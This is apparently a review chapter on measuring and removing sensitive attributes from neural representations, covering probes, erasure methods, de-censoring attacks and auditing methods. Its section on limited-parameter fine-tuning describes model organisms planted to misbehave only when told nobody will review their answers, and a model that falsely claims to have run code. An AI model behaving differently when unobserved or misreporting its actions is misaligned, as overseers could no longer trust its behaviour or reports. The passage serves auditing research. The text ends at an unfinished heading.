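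### General features as an explanation

Song and Shmatikov's explanation is that networks learn general features in their lower layers, and that features good enough for one task serve many others. They also conjecture that varied training data, such as faces of many different people, leads a network to learn more general features.

If this is right, networks trained for different tasks should have similar lower layers. The researchers used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similar two sets of vectors are, to compare gender classifiers with networks trained to predict race or identity. The lower layers were very similar and became so early in training.

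General features should also make a new task easier to learn. Song and Shmatikov replaced the upper layers of the trained models and tuned the result to predict the sensitive attribute from a small dataset. With 4% as much data as the original training set, the converted FaceScrub model identified people 15 percentage points more accurately than a network trained from scratch. The medical records are an exception, with the converted model between 1.2 points worse and 0.4 points better. The paper's text nevertheless describes an advantage in every case.

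A third prediction is that removing an attribute from the lower layers should damage performance on the original task. At the strongest setting tested, removing identity from the first layer of the FaceScrub model reduced accuracy on gender by 45 points, while removing it from the fourth of five layers reduced it by half a point.

The explanation is weaker for the upper layers. It does not account for why a third of the identities can still be recovered from the last layer of a gender classifier, and on FaceScrub even the high-level features of the gender and identity networks were similar. It also does not fit speech models such as Whisper, where linear probes predict gender more accurately from deeper layers than from the first. Part of the reason may be that ordinary training does not penalize surplus information. Once the classifier can predict the task label from z, whatever else z contains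 does not raise the error.

There is little evidence for the conjecture about varied data. Song and Shmatikov trained one gender classifier on images of 50 people and another on the same number of images of 500 people. The first classifier's representations stayed closer to those of an untrained network. But this comparison only measures how far training moved the representations. A more direct test would compare how well an attacker can identify people from each classifier's representations.

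### Two ways to train the information out

The most common method adds a second network D, the training adversary, which predicts the attribute from the representation while the encoder learns to make it fail. The objective is

min over E, C of max over D of the mean of [γ log D(s | z) − log C(y | z)],

where D(s | z) is the probability that the adversary assigns to the true attribute, C(y | z) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true task label, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training adjusts D to raise the first probability, and adjusts the encoder to lower it while keeping the second one high. Many implementations do this in one pass with a gradient reversal layer, which leaves the vectors unchanged on the way to the adversary and flips the sign of the correction on the way back to the encoder.

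If D could be any function, its best average score would be −H(s | z), where H(s | z) is the uncertainty about s that remains given z. The encoder could then lower D's score only by making s harder to predict from z by any method. A real adversary belongs to some limited family V, so its best score is −H_V(s | z). Even perfect training would therefore minimize only I_V(z → s), the usable information defined at the start, for readers in V, and would not limit what readers outside V can extract.

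The other method penalizes mutual information directly, by maximizing

I(z; y) − β I(z; x) − λ I(z; s).

The first term rewards information about the task, the second penalizes information about the input, and the third penalizes information about the attribute. Since the encoder computes z from x alone, I(z; s) = I(z; x) − I(z; x | s). Leakage therefore falls if z carries less information about x overall, or if more of that information concerns parts of x that s does not determine. In practice, a decoder reconstructs x from z and the true s, so repeating s in z would waste capacity. Mutual information is too hard to compute for real networks, so training optimizes a bound on the objective.

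### What removal cost and what de-censoring recovered

Song and Shmatikov call both methods censoring, and they devised a de-censoring attack against them. The attacker first trains a separate model on the auxiliary data to predict the attribute s, which gives an uncensored vector z_aux for each example. The attacker then trains a small network T to map the censored vector z close to z_aux, by minimizing ‖T(z) − z_aux‖², while training the attack model to predict s from T(z). Because T's only input is z, it can make information already in z easier to extract, but it cannot add information about the intercepted input.

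| Dataset and method | Task accuracy | Attack accuracy | Attack after de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, adversarial | 90.38% → 90.15% | 62.18% → 53.28% | 59.38% |
| UTKFace, information penalty | 90.38% → 88.15% | 62.18% → 53.30% | 54.31% |
| FaceScrub, adversarial | 98.77% → 97.90% | 33.65% → 30.23% | 40.37% |
| FaceScrub, information penalty | 98.77% → 97.66% | 33.65% → 10.61% | 16.40% |
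| Places365, adversarial | 91.41% → 90.84% | 31.03% → 12.56% | 19.71% |
| Places365, information penalty | 91.41% → 89.82% | 31.03% → 2.29% | 3.10% |
| Twitter, adversarial | 76.22% → 57.97% | 38.46% → 34.27% | 36.55% |

Adversarial training did little harm to the image models in the table, but de-censoring undid much of its apparent benefit. On Places365, adversarial training cut the attack's accuracy from 31.03% to 12.56%, and de-censoring raised it to 19.71%. On FaceScrub, the de-censored attack did better than the plain attack on the original model, probably because z_aux gave it extra guidance.

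On Twitter, adversarial training lowered performance on the main task by 18 points but lowered the attack's by only four. The information penalty did even worse on PIPA, where face recognition fell from 77.34% to 29.64% while the attacker could still tell whether two faces came from the same photo 82.02% of the time.

A heavier penalty did not reliably weaken the attack. On UTKFace and Yelp, raising γ made the attack more accurate. With the information penalty, raising λ stopped several models from learning their main task without making the attack less accurate, because the reward for rebuilding the input came to dominate and kept information about x in z.

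An earlier study of adversarial removal reported much lower attack accuracy. Song and Shmatikov point out that its attacker was a logistic regression, which is weaker than the adversary the encoder had trained against. Their own attacker had the same architecture as the adversary.

### Why beating one adversary says little about the next

An attacker can recover a hidden attribute even when an adversary with the same architecture seems to have failed to do so. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative while hiding the author's race, which they approximated from dialect. Half the tweets came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

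Without removal, an attacker recovered race from the vectors 64.5% of the time. After 50 passes of adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, and the information seemed to have been removed. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture and data. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the training.

A likely reason is that the adversary has to learn while the encoder keeps changing, whereas the new attacker can train for as long as needed on a fixed encoder. The adversary's low score shows that it cannot currently predict the attribute, but a similar network might still be able to.

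Elazar and Goldberg found that an attacker could recover race from held-out training tweets about 62% of the time, so the encoder had not merely overfitted by hiding race in its training tweets but not in others. Strengthening the adversary with a larger network did not help hide race in this task. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task.

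The gap was wider in the removal experiment by Srivastava and colleagues described earlier, where a weight α set the strength of the penalty. To make the adversary strong, they trained it for 15 passes before adversarial training began and for another five after freezing the encoder.

| Weight α | Speaker named among 251 | EER on new speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | 23.07% | 10.9% |
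| 0.5 | 6.4% | 21.97% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 19.56% | 12.5% |

Hiding the 251 speakers raised the word error rate by 1.6 points. The equal error rate on new speakers fell from 19.38% to 16.26% for men and from 26.46% to 22.45% for women, which shows no sign of added protection. The drop may partly be chance, because the test had only 29 speakers and the overall change amounts to about 35 fewer misses.

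The verification attacker learned from about 1,389 hours of the encoder's output, including copies with added noise, compared with 97 hours for the adversary. It also had to separate any two voices, not just those of 251 particular people. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that this difference in aim, the size of the adversary, the small number of speakers or the choice of α could explain the result. Their experiment changed the first three together, so it does not show which mattered most. None of the four explains well why verification should *improve*. Adversarial training may have rearranged the remaining information into a form that the attacker could use more easily.

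Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) responded to the text results in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They repeated the experiments on age and gender, then tested the attackers on other collections of text. Without any removal, the age attacker was right 67.9% of the time on held-out tweets from the original collection but only 50% to 51% on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. The gender attacker did no better than 52% on any new collection. The attackers had apparently learned quirks of one sample, so there may have been little general leakage to remove.

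This is a good reason to test attackers on new data, but it does not show that adversarial removal is guaranteed to work. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and an attacker with labeled examples from the new data could retrain on them.

### Erasure with a proof

Researchers can edit the finished vectors so that every predictor in a given class provably fails to recover s, instead of training against one adversary. *LEACE* (2023) does this for linear predictors by making the average vector the same for every value of s, which is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear predictor of s from doing better than a constant guess.

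One direction of the proof shows that if every group has the same average vector, a linear predictor can do no better than give everyone the same answer. For a convex loss, such as the log loss that most classifiers minimize, replacing each group's predictions with their average cannot increase the expected loss. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction for the group's average vector, so if the average vectors are equal, the average predictions are too.

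The erasure formula, in the notation used here, is

r(z) = z − W⁺ P W (z − mean of z).

W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes those directions and changes the vectors less than any other linear edit that removes them. For an attribute with two values, the method removes a single direction.

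Removing information about one attribute can have little effect on predicting another. On short biographies encoded by BERT, a language model, *LEACE* reduced a logistic regression's accuracy on gender to chance, while accuracy on the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Making the averages equal does not remove all the information. Suppose one number in a vector is always 0 for women and is −1 or +1, equally often, for men. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but squaring the number reveals the sex every time. Even a cutoff at 0.5 would be right for three people in four if the groups were equal in size. The guarantee covers convex losses, not every possible threshold. Krishnan and colleagues' erasure of gender from wav2vec 2.0, described earlier, also left this kind of information behind.

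A linear reader may also succeed once it looks at people with the same task label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that this is unavoidable when the task and the attribute are related. Take a task with labels 0 and 1, and suppose that, within each label, the average vector is the same whatever the attribute. Call these averages m₀ and m₁. The difference between the overall averages of the two attribute groups is then

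β(m₁ − m₀),

where β is the difference between the groups in how often the label is 1. Erasure over the whole population requires this to be zero. If β is not zero, m₁ must equal m₀, and then no linear predictor can perform the task. An eraser that keeps the task readable must therefore leave the attribute partly readable within at least one label.

He and colleagues found the problem in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. After erasure with *LEACE*, an attacker who used the vectors alone did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so an ordinary audit would have found nothing wrong, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative equalizes the averages within each diagnosis. It recovers most of the lost accuracy on the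 task but leaks about as much within each diagnosis as before. The guarantees of both methods hold only for the data used to fit them.

It is much harder to prove that non-linear readers cannot recover an attribute. *LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can block all such readers without damaging the vectors, because in the worst case the attribute could be present in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the general problem largely open. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that earlier non-linear methods, including adversarial ones, leave attributes partly recoverable. Its own method reduces a statistic that reaches zero only when the vectors and the attribute are independent. The method works in many small steps, which lets the researchers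 track how much task performance is lost along the way.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) also uses a decoder that receives the attribute as a separate input. It proves that if the encoding z is independent of the attribute s, and the decoder can rebuild the original x exactly from z and s, then z has lost the attribute and nothing else. Training is not guaranteed to meet either condition. The proof also assumes that everything else in x is independent of s. Without that assumption, z cannot both erase s completely and preserve everything else.

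### Removing demographics from speaker vectors

Voices probably violate that assumption, because pitch both helps identify a person and suggests their sex. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tried to remove gender, age and accent information from vectors meant for speaker verification. They trained a network on Common Voice to match two clips of the same recording and separate clips of different ones. A linear probe on the network's vectors then predicted gender correctly 89.7% of the time.

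Adversarial training at the strongest setting reduced this to 67.5%, but the equal error rate for verification, which measures usefulness here, rose from 23.8% at the weakest setting to 40.1% at the strongest. How well a small neural network could predict age and accent hardly changed as the setting increased.

The gender figures are hard to interpret. About 80% of the speakers were men, so always guessing "male" would score about 80%, and a score below that does not prove that the information about gender is gone. The scores listed for the two weakest settings are also identical to those of the unmodified network on validation and test data, which looks like a copying error.

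The researchers' second method, a causal bottleneck, splits the vector into two parts. The first learns to predict demographics. The second is used for verification, and adversaries and a penalty on correlation between the parts push demographic information out of it. Probes for gender scored between 58% and 70% on the second part, but its equal error rates ranged from 41% to 69%, where guessing gives 50%. The lower leakage is therefore a weak result, because the second part had also lost most of what distinguishes one speaker from another.

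### What partial removal is worth

Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that removal can be useful even if it doesn't defeat an attacker completely. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, training for transcription alone roughly quadrupled the attacker's equal error rate. Elazar and Goldberg consider adversarial training effective at reducing leakage, though not at eliminating it. In their experiment, the attacker's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 56.0%, while accuracy on the main task dropped by less than three points.

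One of Song and Shmatikov's results is more encouraging than their conclusion that censoring cannot suppress such information. On Places365, the information penalty reduced the attacker's accuracy to 2.29%, or 3.10% after de-censoring, compared with 1.37% for guessing. Performance on the main task fell by 1.6 points. A better attack might recover more, and the model's earlier layers would need protection too, but an attacker with modest resources would learn little from the last layer.

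Partial removal is easiest to justify when it is known which model will use the vectors. A hospital that wants its own linear model to ignore an attribute can choose the model and test whether the erasure works on new patients. A company that sends vectors to an outside server cannot control which models are applied to them. The recipient may have the encoder, labeled recordings and time to train a new model to recover the attribute, and can keep the vectors until better attacks exist.

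## Telling what the model had from what the attacker learned

A company that receives speech vectors may train its own model on thousands of labeled recordings and use it to recover each caller's age. This exposes the callers' ages however much of the inference the company's model performs, but that share matters when measuring what the encoder learned. With enough labeled recordings, such an attacker could train a model to estimate age from the audio itself, so success on the encoder's vectors need not show that the encoder had extracted anything about age.

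Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this objection about language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If a probe finds parts of speech in a model's vectors, do the vectors encode grammar, or "has the probe just learned the task?" If the vectors preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

### What mutual information cannot show

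Shannon's mutual information seems to avoid the problem, because it does not depend on any particular probe. But the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, rules out any gain from computation. For any encoder E, recording x and attribute s,

I(E(x); s) ≤ I(x; s).

The vectors can never hold more information about the speaker than the recording does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove that for the language model BERT the two sides are equal. They assume that no two inputs produce the same vectors, so that in principle some function E⁻¹ recovers the input. Applying the inequality twice gives

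I(x; s) ≥ I(E(x); s) ≥ I(E⁻¹(E(x)); s) = I(x; s).

The first and last terms are equal, so the middle one must equal them too. If we ignore rounding, the assumption is mild, because two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly.

Under the same assumption, a trained speech recognizer, a copy of it with random weights and the raw audio all hold the same amount of information about the speaker. A real encoder may discard some of this information, for example by rounding. Mutual information can therefore measure only what an encoder loses, not what training adds.

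Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless recommend using the strongest probe available. A probe's average loss, H_q(s | z), equals the true remaining uncertainty about s plus the probe's own error, so

I(z; s) ≥ H(s) − H_q(s | z),

and a better probe gives a tighter bound. In their view, learning the task and finding the structure are the same thing. Speaker-privacy tests follow the same logic when they report the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves. This is the right way to find out what is present, but the theorem already gives the answer for any encoder that loses nothing. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a reader can extract the information, and leave the definition of "easily" to others.

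### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang answer their own question by giving the probe a second task that the model cannot have any information about. The real task was to label each word of an English text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they assigned a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

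They tested probes on vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word from the sentence around it.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by more than 20 on the random ones, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered the score on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

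Selective probes can also miss information. On the harder task of finding which word in the sentence each word depends on, a simple bilinear probe was right 89.0% of the time and a network with one hidden layer 92.3%. The network's selectivity was slightly negative, but Hewitt and Liang still conclude that the simpler probe cannot extract some of what ELMo encodes about sentence structure.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that memorize badly. They see no reason to penalize memorization, since knowing a language involves a good deal of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore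 more useful as a warning about a probe than as a measure of a model's knowledge. Researchers still use it this way, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

A speech version of the control task could give each speaker a random label, A or B. If a probe trained on these labels could predict them for other clips of the same speakers, its score for gender might also come partly from memorizing speakers. Herron and colleagues' first probes had this weakness. No probe can predict random labels for new speakers better than chance, so testing on new speakers prevents this kind of memorization without a control task. But a probe could still learn a general rule for recognizing gender from acoustic detail that the encoder merely passed along.

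### Raw input and untrained networks

Researchers can run the same probe on the encoder's input to find out what the encoder contributed. For Srivastava and colleagues' recognizer, this comparison showed that training for transcription had made speakers harder to identify, although the classifier's 46.3% accuracy on the vectors might suggest the opposite on its own.

The baseline has to cover the same stretch of input as the network's vector. Shen and colleagues could identify a speaker from the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 with 94.5% accuracy, averaged over speakers, and from acoustic measurements with only 6.1% accuracy. But each set of measurements described about 20 milliseconds of sound, while the network's vector for one moment can draw on the whole recording. The gap shows that the network combines information about the speaker over time, but not how well a simple acoustic summary of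 the whole recording would have done.

An untrained network is a stricter baseline because it has the same architecture as the trained one. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's initial word vectors through a network with random weights. A linear probe on the result was 96.3% accurate on the real tags, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first layer and 96.6% for its second. The probe was therefore almost as accurate without anything ELMo had learned about context.

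The difference was larger on the random tags, which the same probe learned with 75.7% accuracy from the untrained network, 71.2% from the first layer and 65.2% from the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes work partly by recognizing the word and recalling its usual tag, which is harder from the second layer. If so, a probe on the second layer relies more on what ELMo learned, even though its accuracy on the real tags is barely above the untrained baseline.

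Pimentel and colleagues express such comparisons in bits. Their baseline was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For English, the tags had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe on fastText vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT's vectors reduced it to 0.23, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of 11 languages.

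In Basque, BERT's measured gain over fastText was −0.06 bits, but the true gain cannot be negative. BERT's vector determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so BERT's vectors hold at least as much information as fastText's. The measured gain was negative because the probe learned less from BERT's vectors than from fastText's with the data available. A measure of how easily information can be extracted should account for how difficult it is to learn to extract it.

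### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If Bob already had a trained probe p, she would need −Σ log₂ p(sᵢ | zᵢ) bits, which is the probe's total loss. Since he doesn't, the code length must also account for the probe.

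Their online code pays for it indirectly:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using the vectors, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, from the same starting weights.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels. The better the predictions, the fewer bits she needs.
4. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue, with the total number sent roughly doubling each time.

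The total is short if the probe predicts well after only a few examples. A second method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. Its cost is

KL(β ‖ α) − E over θ from β of Σ log₂ p_θ(sᵢ | zᵢ),

where α is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on beforehand and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the price of the probe and the second is the price of the labels.

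Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech test with a network of two hidden layers. In the table, layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors before they include any context, and the code lengths are for the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
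| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its accuracy was not a sensible measure of what ELMo knows. The code length was shorter for the real tags, as it should be. Accuracy at this layer was misleading for eight of ten versions of the probe, and code length for none. The variational code gave the same result and also pruned units the probe did not need. At ELMo's layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

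Description length also separates what a network learned from what its architecture provides. For a larger set of part-of-speech labels, the online code took 462 kilobits at layer 0, 294 at layer 1 of a network with random weights above the word vectors, and 192 at layer 1 of the trained network. Randomly mixing in the neighboring words accounted for 168 of the 270 kilobits saved. For naming the type of a phrase, the figures were 1,149, 1,081 and 570. The random network accounted for only 68 of the 579 kilobits saved, and the other 511 came from what ELMo had learned.

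Code lengths depend on the number of labels and the type of probe, so they can be compared only within one test. Both codes are still in use, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes.

### Usable information

Description length increases with how much a reader has to learn. Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, instead measures how much the vectors reduce the average loss of the best reader in a family V after it has learned.

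Suppose half the speakers in a collection are women. Without the vectors, the uncertainty about each speaker's sex is 1 bit. If the best linear probe on the vectors has an average loss of 0.3 bits, the linearly usable information is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits. A probe that always gave the right answer a probability of about 81% would have a loss of 0.3 bits.

Now suppose the best linear probe on the raw audio has a loss of 0.95 bits, so only 0.05 bits are usable. The encoder has then added 0.65 bits of linearly usable information, although it has added no Shannon information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes only that wording, because the encoder makes existing information more usable without creating any.

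The definition has two practical advantages. The true value cannot be negative, because V must include predictors that ignore the vectors. And if V is not too flexible, the estimate's error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. Mutual information, by contrast, is much harder to estimate for long vectors.

But the result depends on which V is used. Xu and colleagues trained encoders to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then attacked them with other families. On three datasets common in fairness research, the encoders hid the attribute well from the family they were trained against but failed against others. A privacy test should therefore use the largest V that an attacker could plausibly run. For a claim about the model itself, a V that resembles what the model's next layer can compute is a better choice.

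### Predicting the vectors from the attributes

Even a fair probe score does not measure how much an attribute shapes the vectors. In Shen and colleagues' study, probes on the best layers of wav2vec 2.0 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these numbers are not on a common scale. The researchers therefore built an encoding probe, which predicts the vectors from the attributes.

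The encoding probe is a linear model whose inputs are acoustic measurements, speech sounds, grammar, word meanings and the speaker's identity. Its score is the unexplained variance,

UV = SS_res / SS_tot,

the share of the variation in the vectors that the inputs fail to predict. The contribution of speaker identity is UV without the speaker labels minus UV with all the inputs. If other inputs already carry the same information, leaving out the speaker labels makes little difference, so the method allows for overlap between attributes.

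At every layer of wav2vec 2.0 before any tuning, leaving out the acoustic measurements or the speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker. Speaker identity can account for little of the variation and still be easy for a classifier to detect. If each person's vectors are shifted slightly but consistently, the classifier can pick up the shift even though most of the variation comes from what the person is saying.

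Tuning wav2vec 2.0 to identify speakers reversed the pattern in the upper layers. Without the speaker labels, the other inputs explained almost none of the variation. Speech sounds contributed almost nothing to these layers, but an ordinary probe could still predict the sounds well above the baseline. The task alone may not explain the reversal, because another version, tuned to identify speakers from a different dataset, looked much like the untuned model.

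Comparisons between attributes are less reliable than comparisons of one attribute across models. When Shen and colleagues reduced the word-meaning input from 100 numbers to 25, its measured contribution fell to about 57% of the original, so part of an attribute's apparent importance comes from how many numbers describe it. A small contribution also does not protect the speaker, since an attacker needs only enough information to tell people apart.

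### From readable to used

An encoding probe still measures correlation, so it cannot replace interventions that erase an attribute (as Krishnan and colleagues did with gender) or shift it from one value toward another.

A worse output may only mean that the edit damaged something else, as in the HuBERT test described earlier. An unchanged output can also mislead, because the model may be using part of the information that the edit missed, or later layers may have undone the change. Applying an equally large change in a random direction would help separate these cases.

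Bourrel and colleagues, whose male-to-female shift in wav2vec 2.0 came up earlier, tested whether such shifts would narrow the gaps in speech recognizers' accuracy between groups of speakers. HuBERT, for example, had a word error rate of 11.96% for native Spanish speakers reading an English passage and 3.30% for native English speakers. The recognizer might make fewer mistakes if the Spanish speakers' vectors were more like the English speakers' vectors.

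For each pair of groups, they calculated a direction v at one layer. One method took the average vector of the group with fewer errors minus that of the group with more. The other used the weights of a linear probe. While the recognizer processed a clip from the group with more errors, they changed its vectors H at every moment to

H + α v / ‖v‖,

where α sets the size of the shift. They then checked how often a probe at the next layer assigned the clips to the target group, and counted the word errors.

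| Recognizer and shift | Clips the probe assigned to the target group | Error gap before the shift | Change in word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, male to female | 5.52% → 99.87% | 0.76 points | −0.24 points |
| HuBERT, teens to forties | 17.87% → 98.48% | 9.87 points | −0.44 points |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English | 2.78% → 47.22% | 8.66 points | −0.68 points |
| wav2vec 2.0, male to female | 8.09% → 99.87% | 3.55 points | +0.12 points |

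The Spanish-to-English shift moved the probe's reading least and reduced errors most, but it closed only about 8% of the gap, in a test of just 36 clips. Whisper's improvement was almost a third of its original gap between men and women, but that gap was under one point. In 22 follow-up tests, nine settings gave reductions distinguishable from zero, all below 0.7 points. Even these may be partly luck, because the researchers chose the settings after an exploratory search.

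In wav2vec 2.0, the shift had almost disappeared by the final layer, where the probe classified 40.56% of clips as female, compared with 39.67% without the shift. In Whisper, the shift persisted, raising the share of clips classified as female at the last layer from 5.13% to 96.53%, and the transcripts still changed little.

So a direction that controls a probe's reading may have little effect on the transcript. The recognizers may still use gender, age or accent. A Spanish speaker's pronunciation changes from one sound to the next, and adding the same vector at every moment cannot correct that. The researchers also did not test random directions for comparison, so even the small improvements may have little to do with the attribute they meant to shift.

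### Eliciting and teaching

The same objection applies more strongly to fine-tuning a language model, because fine-tuning changes the model itself. A researcher who suspects a model has an unused ability can train it on examples and see whether the ability appears. If the model then performs well, the training may have elicited an ability it already had or taught it a new one.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, limit how much the training can change. They found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fine-tuned one. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them can hold at most 200 bytes, about one or two sentences of text. That is too little to contain a complex skill, so most of what the skill requires must already have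 been in the model.

The number of parameters only limits how much a model could have learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) instead estimates how much it did learn, using the online code. Excess description length is

EDL = Σ −log₂ p_{i−1}(yᵢ | xᵢ) − Σ −log₂ p_n(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p_{i−1} is the model before it trains on example i and p_n is the final model. The first sum is the cost of sending the answers while the model learns, and the second is the cost if the receiver had the final model from the start. Voita and Titov use the same difference to estimate the cost of a probe.

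Suppose two models are trained on 1,000 yes-or-no questions and both end up needing 0.1 bits per answer, or 100 bits for the whole set. The first starts at 1 bit per answer and reaches 0.1 after ten examples, so its online code is 10 + 99 = 109 bits long, an excess of 9 bits. The second improves slowly and averages 0.5 bits per answer, so its code is 500 bits long, an excess of 400. The first model therefore learned very little from the examples, even though it ends up as good as the second.

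Accuracy and ordinary description length do not clearly show whether training elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one, since performance improves with more data in both cases. *Bits That Count* reports that when training elicits an ability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of the model's maximum performance. However, a simple new habit, such as ending every answer with the same word, also takes few bits to specify. A low bit count is therefore better evidence of elicitation when comparable behaviors that the model lacks take more bits to teach.

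### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, make this comparison for behaviors that models show only in unusual situations. They choose a random fraction p of the trainable weights and train only those, usually for 100 steps, on examples of the suspected behavior. Another language model then scores how strongly the behavior appears in answers to new prompts. They divide this score by the score after training all the trainable weights:

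recovered elicitability = e(p) / e(100%).

A value near 1 means that training a small fraction works almost as well as training everything. To interpret the value, researchers repeat the test on models that seem to lack the behavior, or train the same model on behaviors it seems to lack.

They first tested the method on five model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden property. Each was a version of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. One left out warnings about obvious dangers. Each had a matching control model that behaved well under the same instructions. Ten kinds of prompt attack could not distinguish the models from their controls. With 5% of the trainable weights and 450 examples, all five showed their own hidden behavior more strongly than the controls did.

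Kane and colleagues then trained every model organism on examples of all five behaviors. Four of the five models learned their own hidden behavior almost as well with 5% of the weights as with all of them, which was not true of the other behaviors. The fifth model, which left long tasks unfinished, learned even its own behavior poorly. The method also distinguished seven models in AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviors, from the original Qwen3-14B. The training examples for this test were related to the planted behaviors but not identical to them.

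The method works only when an intermediate fraction of the weights is trained. No model learns anything if too few are trained, and if all of them are, models with and without the behavior learn it about equally well, as one would expect of a very powerful probe given Hewitt and Liang's objection.

Kane and colleagues also tested behaviors that nobody had planted. An earlier automated search had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. The researchers trained 5% of the weights in a LoRA adapter, a far smaller share of the whole model. Recovered elicitability was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviors.

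The difference is large, but the failed search does not prove that the model lacked the other two behaviors. Developers usually train models not to abuse users or encourage drug use, which could make both behaviors harder to bring out whether or not the model had a hidden tendency toward them.

Kane and colleagues used more neutral comparisons in a test with Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. They trained it on distressed answers, on answers in Greek and on answers full of references to birds. Training 5% of the adapter produced nearly as much distress as training all of it, while the other two behaviors needed at least 25%. But in a comparison with two other models, they report that Gemma needed 15% to 25% to reproduce its full level of distress. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

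Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behavior or reports one that is absent. The method also requires examples of the suspected behavior and does not reveal what triggers that behavior. Above all, their study measures behaviors, not facts. An auditor can train a model on examples of false claims about running code without knowing when the model makes such claims. To look for a hidden fact in the same way, the auditor would have to include the fact in the training examples, and the model could then learn it from those examples.

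## What audio and chat models encode, use and say about a person

An audio language model is a chat model that accepts recordings as well as text, so it can answer questions about a speaker, unlike a speech recognizer. In most of these models, a speech encoder, often derived from Whisper, turns the recording into vectors. A projector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, and the language model then writes the answer. Researchers can probe for an attribute at each stage and compare the results with the model's answer.

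### Speaking style from encoder to answer

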